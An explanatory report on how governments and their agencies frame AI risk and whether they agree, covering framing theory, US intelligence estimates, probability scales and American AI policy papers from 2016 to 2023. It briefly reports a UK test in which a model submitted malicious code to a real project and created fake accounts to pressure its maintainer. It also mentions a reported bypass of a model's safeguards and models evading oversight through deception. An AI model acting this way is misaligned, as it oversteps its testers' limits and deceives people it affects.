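# How governments frame AI risk, and whether their agencies agree on the threat

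## What does it mean for a government to frame AI risk, and what counts as agreement?

Governments describe the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through many separate bodies. Finance ministries, intelligence services, export-control offices and technical institutes each issue warnings that include some idea of what could go wrong, why it would happen and what the state should do about it. Scholars of politics and communication call such a description a frame. Some governments also have committees that combine these descriptions into one threat assessment, an official judgement of which dangers the state faces, how likely they are and how bad they would be. Officials with quite different worries can sign the same sentence, so readers of the resulting documents cannot easily tell whether the bodies agree on the worst dangers or only use the same words for them.

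Reactions to one family of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) show how widely descriptions of the risk can differ. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting. A source quoted in Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* said the meeting was meant to ensure that the banks knew the risk and defended their systems. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, described the banks' fear more specifically: an outage that would stop them from sending money.

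The Commerce Department acted on a different description of the risk. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, reports that the department's export-control office ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Hoefer had no public text of the order, and the report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos rests on a single source. Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it. Still, an order that restricts access by nationality makes sense only if the danger comes from foreign users.

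The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, gave a third description. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI (2026) traced the episode in part to a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect the limits its testers had set. The remedies for such a failure are alignment research, tighter containment and closer monitoring. A nationality check would not address it, because the model overstepped its instructions while its own testers were using it.

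The remedies can also work against each other. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026) reported an open letter in which dozens of security experts complained that the June order had taken the best models away from defenders. If the main danger is unrepaired software in banks, they had a point, at least until the government lifted the restrictions. It had done so by 30 June, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The bank meeting concerned the April model and the other two episodes a later one, but that explains little of the difference in how the threat was described. The foreign-rival description was already available in April, when Anthropic warned, in a post quoted in Fox News' *Bessent, Powell summon Wall Street CEOs for emergency meeting*, that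 abilities like those of Mythos Preview could "empower adversaries of the United States and its allies".

### Frames and shared images

The standard definition of framing comes from *Framing*, a short article by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). In his account, a writer frames a subject by picking out certain features and making them prominent, so that readers come away with one reading rather than another. He gave frames four functions, which are to define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In his example, American news coverage that used the Cold War frame picked out foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. Government papers on AI mostly express moral judgement by assigning responsibility, so a frame here means a description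 of what the danger is, what causes it, who is responsible and what someone should do about it.

Compared on those four functions, the three accounts of Mythos differ less than they first seem to. All of them start from a model that is very good at attacking software, but they diagnose different causes: whoever attacks a bank, a foreign power, or the model's own conduct. The cause an agency settles on almost determines its remedy. Entman noted that a text need not perform all four functions, and the reported message to the banks had a clear remedy but hardly any moral judgement.

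Frames also work by leaving things out. Entman retold an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the experimenters described the same option as 400 deaths, 22 percent chose it. The effect is probably weaker on officials, who have staff and rival memos while these subjects had only a paragraph, but the experiment shows that wording alone can change people's choices.

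When agencies argue over how to frame a problem, most of their officials still take some assumptions about it for granted. Morton Halperin, a Pentagon official in the 1960s and the author of *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), called these assumptions shared images. In an interview about the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, he told Time's *The Rules of the Game* that an official who disagreed with the shared images had to hide it, "or no one will take you seriously on particular policy issues." Someone who thought that Vietnam did not matter could have no credible opinion on how to fight there. By Halperin's account, the senior diplomat George Ball endorsed one of the proposals to begin the bombing because colleagues would have stopped listening to him on everything else if he had rejected bombing outright.

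Members of a government can disagree openly and still share an assumption that nobody has examined. Entman described something close to this in the debate before the 1991 Gulf War. American leaders disagreed about whether to fight at once or try sanctions first, with war likely later. Hardly any of them argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and a critic who did was outside the range of acceptable opinion.

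How officials come to hold the same assumptions depends partly on where their agency is placed in government. The political scientist Daniel Drezner compared bodies founded to promote an idea, some insulated from the rest of government and some embedded in a more powerful department. An insulated body can build a strong culture of its own but has trouble spreading its ideas. An embedded body is less likely to survive in its original form, but if it does, close contact with other bureaucracies can lead them to hold more ideas in common. An AI testing centre inside a trade ministry is embedded, and either could influence the other's ideas.

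Officials can share images of the world and still disagree about the threat. *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of Halperin's book, covers the American decision in 1967 to build an antiballistic missile system. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced the system as a defence against China, in a speech that mostly argued against such systems, and warned against expanding it into a shield against the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading senators described it as the beginning of that shield. The first construction work looked no different from what an anti-Soviet system would have required. There were at least two accounts of the threat behind the decision, held by people who, in the chapter's words, "see the world in very different ways" while sharing some images of it.

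### Kinds of AI risk

Officials writing about AI often blur two distinctions, the first of which concerns the size of the harm. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts crises by the ability of states to respond. Emergencies call for a local response and disasters for a regional one. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response, is at first unmanageable or mismanaged, and causes large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in the irreversible collapse of civilisation or in human extinction. CNAS complained that people use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, so the fierce dispute over extinction obscures dangers that defence officials would otherwise recognise as their responsibility, such as a biological attack or an unintended nuclear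 exchange.

The CNAS scale measures harm against a state's capacity, so the same event could be a catastrophe in one country and a disaster in a better prepared one. Their governments could then rate it differently while agreeing on the facts. The scale's definition of catastrophe can also include a financial meltdown that kills nobody. From here on, this report uses "catastrophic risk" a little more narrowly, to mean the possibility of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of a society. Existential risk is the subset of catastrophic risk that involves extinction or permanent ruin.

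The other distinction concerns how the harm comes about. In misuse, people use an AI system to cause harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or making a weapon. In loss of control, AI systems cause harm by acting outside human direction, and people cannot readily stop them. Society-wide harm builds up as many institutions come to depend on AI and on one another, without a single attacker or runaway system behind it. For instance, automated trading might set off a financial collapse, or synthetic media might degrade public information until a state can no longer manage a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers, calls AI risks systemic in this sense because they arise from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure. It also mentions accidents as a separate category. An accident that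 people can halt is not loss of control, and it counts as society-wide harm only if it spreads.

The size of an AI harm and the mechanism behind it vary independently. Misuse ranges from petty fraud to an engineered pandemic, and an uncontrolled system might do anything from filing bad code to something irreversible. The July incident at UK AISI was small. Mythos 5 went beyond its limits, but no real-world harm followed, and calling it a "failure of alignment" is a weaker claim than saying people could no longer stop the system. An agency can therefore accept that AI poses catastrophic risk while thinking only of misuse and considering loss of control far-fetched. When a joint document refers to "catastrophic AI risk", readers can't tell from the phrase alone which mechanism its signatories meant.

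### Four tests of agreement

"Do the agencies agree?" is too coarse a question for material like this. It breaks into four:

1. Do two bodies list the same risks?
2. Do they give those risks similar likelihood and severity?
3. Do they name the same causes?
4. Do they rank the risks alike for action?

These tests are this reference's own, and no agency has agreed to meet them. Tests 1 and 3 follow Entman's first two functions of framing. Test 4 is a harder version of his remedy function, because agencies find it easier to recommend many things than to say which comes first. Test 2 is not in his scheme and comes from what threat assessments ordinarily contain.

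Two invented agencies show how the answers can come apart. One supervises banks and the other tests AI models.

| | Bank supervisor | Testing institute |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | Cyberattack, biological weapon, loss of control | Cyberattack, biological weapon, loss of control |
| Chance of serious loss of control within ten years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Likely result if it happens | A costly outage | Mass deaths |
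| Main cause of a major AI cyberattack | Criminals who obtain a capable model | AI agents that exceed their instructions |
| First claim on new money | Repair of bank software | Containment and monitoring of models |

The two lists are identical, so the agencies pass the first test and could publish a joint statement, but a minister who read only that statement would not learn that they fail the other tests. Their estimates for loss of control differ fiftyfold, and they disagree about the scale of harm it would cause. Both fear a cyberattack but would look for its source in different places, and each would spend the next budget on something the other ranks lower.

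Real disagreements take the same form. The Federation of American Scientists describes how three schools of opinion would see AI-assisted cyberattacks. People who regard AI as mostly hype think the concern is overrated. Those who see AI as a powerful but normal technology expect defensive tools to spread over a couple of decades and keep the danger manageable. Those who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may foresee autonomous attacks beyond human control in the near future and want a revolution in regulation. All three groups could include "AI-enabled cyberattack" on a list of risks. The federation's briefing also helps locate the dispute by treating risk as a function of threat (who acts, with what intentions and abilities), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence. If two agencies arrive at the same overall rating, one because attackers have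 improved and the other because the targets are weak, they would pass test 2 but fail test 3.

Agreement on action is weak evidence that agencies would pass the other tests, as the 1967 missile decision shows. Failing only the fourth test is also weak evidence of broader disagreement, because a bank supervisor with no authority over AI companies has good reason to put bank software first, whatever it believes about AI models.

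Many official documents call a risk "serious" without giving a probability or a comparison. Nobody can apply the second test to two such documents, so they have not passed it. An agency that says nothing about a whole category of risk may reject the danger, or may regard it as another office's job. The tests also measure only official positions. In the Time interview, Halperin warned against reading real beliefs into the arguments of government memos, which he said neither writer nor reader always believed.

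### Why agreement can mislead and divergence can help

Bodies that pass all four tests may still be wrong together. The Vietnam memos read uniformly partly because, Halperin said, officials got together on their rationales, "lest differences make the President unwilling to act." Consensus of that kind reflects the wish for a decision. It adds almost nothing to the evidence for the view agreed on. (Bureaucratic bargaining and groupthink have a literature of their own, which bears on how joint assessments come about.)

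Agreement between agencies counts for more when each reached its view separately. Hoefer's account of the June export order shows how easily they could all rely on the same source instead. The government acted after another company reported that it had bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding, and at least one security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. If five agencies had endorsed the alarm because of that one report, their agreement would still have rested on a single piece of evidence.

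Agencies often diverge because they sensibly divide the work. *Informing the Leader*, a study of advice in international crises, argues that defence ministries build expertise on an adversary's forces and foreign ministries on its politics, so their advisers stress different things. They also differ in how sure they sound, because analysts can often count and locate forces, while an adversary's domestic politics is harder to assess. The same is probably true of AI. A testing institute can run a model a hundred times and record what it does. An intelligence service judging whether a rival would use such a model against a power grid has less evidence and should give a wider range in its estimate.

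Agencies' duties also conflict, even within one department. In July 2026 the Air Force told military contractors to strip Anthropic's products from weapons software, while senior officials of the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's signals intelligence service, argued that without Anthropic's Mythos model it would be far harder to repair flaws in Pentagon systems, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Whoever had to decide between them needed both arguments. A compromise text calling the model "a source of both risk and opportunity" would have satisfied everybody but left those arguments out. A joint assessment can preserve them by recording one agency's disagreement as a dissent, provided that the agency also gives its reasons.

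## How do government processes turn many agencies' views into one assessment?

The United States has a formal procedure for combining several agencies' views and recording where they differ. It produces a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' most authoritative judgement on a single question, such as whether a country is building nuclear weapons. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), manages the work. The procedure developed around foreign armies and weapons programmes, and parts of it are poorly suited to AI.

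### How agencies write an intelligence estimate

Senior civilian and military officials and the chairs of congressional committees can request an estimate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. The National Intelligence Council can also start one itself, and the Director of National Intelligence authorises the work. One of the council's officers then writes the terms of reference, a paper that sets the questions, divides up the drafting and fixes a timetable. The agencies comment on this paper before drafting begins.

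The terms of reference determine much of the framing. If they cover how China might use AI in cyberattacks, the estimate will be about misuse by a foreign state. An agency that worries more about loss of control over AI has to object before drafting begins, because after that its concern will be outside the estimate's scope.

*Intelligence Estimates* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) explains that estimates cover foreign developments and do not compare American capabilities and plans with foreign ones. It gives an example from late 1990, when intelligence assessments (though not a formal NIE) concluded that a war against Iraq would last at least six months and cause many casualties, but the ground war took days. A former Senate staff member complained that nobody had told the intelligence committee what American forces could do, or even that they would use stealth aircraft. Estimates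 would leave out even more about AI, since American companies build many of the most capable models. An estimate limited to foreign threats would normally not cover a model that escaped control in an American data centre.

Analysts from several agencies write the first draft. They seldom add much evidence, according to a 2004 review by senior intelligence officials that the Congressional Research Service quotes. The drafters had usually written the earlier papers that the estimate drew on, and most of the work was compiling old judgements and debating disputed points.

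Agency representatives debate the draft in coordination meetings, where they go through it line by line and decide how much confidence to attach to each main judgement, according to *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 memo from Harvard's Belfer Center. They also check the sources with the officers who collected the information. The whole process normally takes several months and can take more than a year. For the 2007 estimate on terrorist threats to the United States, the council began roundtables on the terms of reference in October 2006 and had a draft ready for coordination the following May, according to an account on the security site OODA Loop.

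The meetings can also weaken the content of an estimate. The Belfer Center warned of "lowest common denominator" language, or wording weak enough for every agency to accept. John McLaughlin, a CIA deputy director who had been in charge of the estimates, made a similar complaint to the 9/11 Commission.

An agency that refuses the common wording can ask for a dissent. American law requires estimates to include the agencies' alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate". A dissent may appear in a footnote or in the main text, but the main conclusions still count as the official position of the Director of National Intelligence. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which binds all the intelligence agencies, adds that analysts should tell readers about significant differences of judgement. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* contains a similar rule for differences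 between British departments.

The heads of the agencies, meeting as the National Intelligence Board, approve the final text. It then goes to the President, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of Congress.

### Probability words

Agencies cannot tell whether they agree on a likelihood unless they use words the same way, so both governments tie certain terms to ranges of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists the British terms and explains that analysts use words because most of their evidence is not quantitative and a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise.

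| British term | British range | American terms | American range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
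| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scales work tolerably well in the middle. At the bottom, where most estimates of catastrophe belong, the British scale can hide a very large disagreement. Suppose two departments assess the same AI catastrophe over the same period and agree that it would cost £1 trillion. One puts the chance at 0.1 percent and the other at 4 percent. Their expected losses, meaning probability multiplied by cost, are:

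- 0.001 × £1 trillion = £1 billion
- 0.04 × £1 trillion = £40 billion

Both departments can correctly write "remote chance". Suppose that a programme costing £10 billion would remove the danger entirely. The programme would cost ten times the loss it prevents on the first department's figures, and a quarter of the loss it prevents on the second's. A minister who saw only the shared phrase would not know that the departments' figures support opposite decisions.

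A gap that wide cannot open up under "likely", because the top of that range is only about 1.4 times the bottom. The lowest British range runs down to zero, so there is no limit to how far apart two users of "remote chance" can be. The American scale starts at 1 percent and limits the difference to a factor of five, but then it has no term at all for a chance of 0.1 percent. (The British risk register scores likelihood on a separate numerical scale.)

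Ordinary readers may also misjudge the next range up. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...*, reported on a survey in which dozens of current and former government officials put the risk of losing control of AI at 10 percent or higher. Most people would find even 10 percent alarming, but an American analyst who gave that estimate would have to call the outcome "very unlikely".

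British analysts separately rate their confidence in an estimate as high, moderate or low, according to the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis and how complex or fast-moving the subject is. One department might hold its 0.1 percent estimate with high confidence and the other its 4 percent estimate with low confidence. The minister would then know where more research could change the answer. But a confidence rating does not show the estimates themselves, so for dangers this unlikely, the agencies would have to give at least a rough figure alongside the word.

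### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

The estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes is the best-known failure of this procedure, and it included dissents that turned out to be right. Leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee requested it while Congress was considering war. The agencies took four weeks to produce it and finished on 1 October 2002.

The agencies agreed on much of the estimate, in which they told Congress that Iraq had chemical weapons, biological weapons, and missiles that exceeded United Nations limits, and that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. According to the Congressional Research Service, all the agencies believed Iraq was determined to rebuild its weapons programmes and had made some progress.

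The nuclear judgement relied heavily on a purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies, including the CIA, thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had the government's main centrifuge expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use and probably meant for artillery rockets. It still accepted, on other evidence, that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau relied on Energy's technical judgement about the tubes, but it also found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons.

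Counting the agencies on each side gives a misleading picture of this dispute. Energy agreed with the majority about the programme but rejected the majority's most important evidence. The two dissents on the tubes were also not independent, because State had taken its technical view from Energy. But Energy's experts knew the most about centrifuges, and a majority of agencies could not make up for that expertise.

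Both dissents appeared in the classified estimate, State's in a passage of its own. In the unclassified paper it issued a few days later, the intelligence community said only that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, without identifying the agencies that disagreed or describing their expertise. Congress voted to authorise force on 10 and 11 October. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the United Nations in February 2003, he acknowledged a controversy over the tubes but sided with the majority against his own department's analysts. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

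According to the Belfer Center, the Senate committee later criticised the agencies for what it called layering, which meant building new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. If a conclusion depends on three steps, and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 51 percent likely. Arguments about AI catastrophe often depend on a similar chain, in which someone obtains a capable model, gets past its safeguards, builds a weapon with it and then defeats the defences. An agency that takes the first two steps from another agency's paper may report them as settled.

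Agencies changed some of their practices afterwards. The Belfer Center credited the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme with stating confidence levels more clearly, using an outside group to test alternative explanations, and including dissenting views in the main text.

### Committees that produce a decision

Many of the same agencies also attend White House policy committees, but each of these committees works towards a recommendation or a set of options, not an assessment. In the National Security Council system, officials from the departments concerned first meet in working-level committees. They pass issues they cannot settle up to a committee of deputy heads, then to one of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President.

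Officials who negotiate a presidential order represent departments that will have to pay for the decision and carry it out, so they bargain. A department that loses must implement the order, which does not record its dissent. The officials can agree on a decision without agreeing on the threat, as the missile defence decision of 1967 showed, so a presidential order on AI is poor evidence of what the agencies believe.

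Intelligence officials have traditionally tried to keep policymakers out of analysis and coordination. An older CIA document lists this exclusion among the main safeguards of an estimate's integrity.

That separation has weakened. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council assessed that a Venezuelan gang had not entered the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government, which undercut the administration's legal case for deporting alleged members. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the assessment, and that Gabbard removed him after he refused. She also removed the vice chair, according to The Week's *Gabbard fires intelligence chiefs after Venezuela report*, and said she was fighting politicisation. The council could still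 reach unwelcome conclusions after that. Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* (2026) mentions a leaked report in which the council doubted that even a large-scale American attack would bring down Iran's government. But around 20 of the council's staff, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, left or lost their posts in the summer of 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*.

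In October 2026 the new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also took charge of AI policy discussions at the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The arrangement could bring intelligence to decision-makers faster, but the official responsible for estimates of the threat now also leads the debate over policies that those estimates might support or undermine. Curlee and Feinberg also claim that the administration has gutted the National Security Council's inter-agency process, but they say so in passing, in a fiercely critical essay, and give no details.

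### Asking experts separately

A Delphi survey removes the bargaining, since nobody has to sign a common text. Experts answer the same questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers if they wish. They aren't told which opinions come from senior people.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method to compare 24 kinds of AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would take practical,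 cost-effective precautions.

Without new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate was for dangerous capabilities in AI systems, at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent and the concentration of power at 18 percent. With precautions, the estimates for the first two fell to about 12 percent, and those for all 24 risks remained above 5 percent.

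These figures are very high, but an expert could expect a "catastrophic" outcome in which nobody died. The term covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an equivalent harm to something like democracy. The panel consisted of people who study AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and each rated only the fields they knew. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. They cite forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, though for a far larger disaster, with about 800 million deaths. All of those estimates would be a "remote chance" on the British scale.

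Averages can also hide disagreement as thoroughly as a negotiated sentence does. Two experts who answered 1 percent and 42 percent would produce the same average as two who both answered 21.5 percent. The experts in this study differed most over how likely catastrophic outcomes are, and Saeri and colleagues report that the method exposed this gap but did not resolve it. They found much more agreement that the developers of general-purpose AI and governments bear the main responsibility for dealing with the risks.

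Participants' priorities also varied widely. Each could choose three main concerns from the full list, and only 26.8 percent chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers had supplied the list, so the exercise didn't test whether participants would agree on which risks belonged on it. A government could run the same exercise among its agencies and publish the distribution of answers. It would learn more about how far they agree than it could from a joint statement, but it would still have to decide what to do about their differences.

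### Why agencies converge, or fail to

Political scientists and psychologists have offered rival explanations of agreement inside governments. Graham Allison and Morton Halperin started from the interests of organisations. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Allison argued that much of what looks like a government's choice results from bargaining among officials whose stances depend on their posts. Halperin added that officials tend to equate the national interest with the health of their own organisation, meaning its budget, its independence and the mission it considers its own.

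If they are right, each agency will rank first the AI danger that its own powers address, and its view will change when its duties do. Agencies will readily agree on a long list of risks, since adding one harms none of them, but they will argue over which comes first. The responses to Mythos fit this well, with financial officials worrying about banks and export-control officials about foreigners.

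The main objection to explaining agencies' positions by their interests is that a critic can nearly always find an interest behind a position once an agency has taken it. The Energy Department's technical knowledge is enough to explain its stand on the aluminium tubes, and its interests add little. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that presidents appoint the senior officials and choose whose advice to hear, so bargaining matters mainly when a president allows it. A fairer test would look at how agencies rate dangers outside their remit. If a bank supervisor with nothing to gain from AI containment rated loss of control as highly as a testing institute did, organisational interest could hardly explain the supervisor's rating.

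In an influential 1992 essay, Peter Haas offered an explanation based on epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised specialists who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Officials facing a technical problem they do not understand turn to these specialists for advice and often hire them. The specialists then carry the same beliefs into several ministries and countries. Haas had earlier studied the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where marine scientists helped bring together governments that had little else in common.

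For AI, his account implies that agencies that share staff and tests will come to agree. The British and American testing institutes might then agree with each other sooner than either agrees with its own government's trade or defence officials. But a community has to hold common beliefs before it can spread them, and the Delphi panel suggests that AI specialists share a view of who is responsible for the risks but not of how likely the worst outcomes are. Governments also choose which experts to admit, and two agencies may agree simply because they hired people who already held the same views.

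In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis studied fiascos such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He argued that members of a close-knit group can come to value unanimity so much that they stop examining the alternatives. The danger grows when the group is isolated and under stress, and when its leader has already made a preference known. By this reasoning, a small, secretive task force assessing AI in a crisis would agree quickly and with too much confidence. It might settle on alarm or on complacency, and the absence of any dissent would be the warning sign.

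The Senate committee blamed groupthink for the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, and found it so pervasive that the agencies never used their procedures for challenging assumptions. Robert Jervis, a scholar of intelligence failures, objected that Janis's theory of groupthink concerns small groups whose members know one another, while the estimate came from large and often rival organisations. Two agencies dissented on the central piece of evidence. Analysts could have gone wrong on the rest without groupthink, because Iraq had owned such weapons before and was obstructing inspectors.

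One of Janis's remedies was to bring in outsiders to challenge the group, but outsiders have their own loyalties. In 1976 the Ford administration had Team B, a panel of hardline outside experts, write an estimate of Soviet strategic forces to compete with the agencies' official one. According to *Breaking the ONE* (2022), a working paper on the episode, most scholars have regarded the exercise as an attempt to appease opponents of arms control.

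## How did US inter-agency bodies describe AI risk from 2016 to 2024?

A White House science council wrote the first of the main public papers on AI risk that the American government wrote or paid for between 2016 and January 2025. Later ones came from a commission, the President's staff, the Homeland Security Department and a contractor. None of the papers was an intelligence estimate, and their writers did not have to record dissents as intelligence analysts do. Readers therefore have to look for disagreement in what each paper omits and in which agency received which task.

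### The 2016 report on the future of AI

The National Science and Technology Council coordinates science policy across the executive branch. In May 2016 it set up a subcommittee on AI, with members from 20 departments and agencies and seven White House offices. Members' agencies ranged from the CIA and the National Security Agency to the Education Department and the Social Security Administration. The council published the subcommittee's work as *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in October, after five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for comments.

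The members treated AI mainly as a set of products that would soon be in wide use. In the executive summary, they discussed self-driving cars and drones, unfair automated decisions about people, wage inequality, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. On safety, they worried most about systems that work in a laboratory but fail in unforeseen conditions. They did not mention biological or chemical weapons in the summary, and they wrote there mostly about how AI could help defenders when they discussed cybersecurity.

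The report describes a superintelligence scenario in which machines design ever better machines until people lose control of their future or die out. The council's Committee on Technology, which reviewed the text, concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy."

It gave two reasons. The first was that the committee accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI able to match people across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away. A footnote gave a wider range of expert opinion, from 2030 to centuries away. The second was that the right policies for the near and medium term would be almost identical whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, the committee thought the government should address existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on the longer-term ones.

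The argument about identical policies has merit, because officials don't need to choose between two beliefs about the future if both justify the same action today. But whether the policies match depends on how soon the danger is expected. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years would want the government to monitor large training runs and test models for attempts to escape control. Those measures are hard to justify if the danger is decades away. In 2023 the government did require companies to report their largest training runs.

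The forecast may have been a shared image in Halperin's sense. Twenty agencies could accept it easily because it only required them to watch for milestones in the technology. At least one outsider objected at the time: Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin researcher who had written a 2002 book on superintelligent machines. He argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the report's underestimate had led to weak recommendations on transparency.

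### The commission and competition with China

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in a 2018 defence bill, was not strictly an inter-agency body. According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose who served on it. Its fifteen commissioners included technology executives, academics and national security professionals, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair. Departments took part by lending civilian and military staff, according to the commission's *Letter from the Executive Director*.

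The commissioners thought the main danger was that the United States would fall behind. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quotes their warning that the country's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War and that China could overtake it in AI within a decade. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reports that they wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They did not recommend a complete break with China. Jodi Xu Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that they thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology.

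In 2016, the science council's members had worried about unreliable systems and wanted careful testing, whereas the commissioners blamed a capable rival and a slow American government and wanted faster action. The report's opening chapter covered more dangers than the headlines suggested, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, disinformation and engineered pathogens, but it discussed them largely as things that adversaries would do.

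Congress had instructed the commission to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence, according to the mandate quoted in *The Final Report*. The commissioners could therefore easily find that the country was developing AI too slowly, but they would have had to go against their mandate to find that it was developing AI too fast.

The members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence unanimously approved its final report on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The vote is not evidence that agencies agreed, because the agencies that had lent staff did not vote. The commission made its recommendations easy to adopt by supplying draft laws and executive orders along with the report's 16 chapters.

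### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed a much broader document on 30 October 2023, after heavy lobbying and two days before the first international summit on AI safety opened at Bletchley Park. The text, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), includes a legal definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without hand-labelled examples, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and can be used in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

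1. making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
3. evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model fits the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from exploiting these abilities. The drafters were therefore concerned with what a model could do without its safeguards, which anyone can try to remove from a model they have downloaded.

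The order's computing threshold was separate from this definition. It was a temporary rule for deciding who had to report to the government until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

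Companies had to report how they protected their models from theft and what they had found in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued its own guidance, they had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help non-state groups obtain biological weapons.

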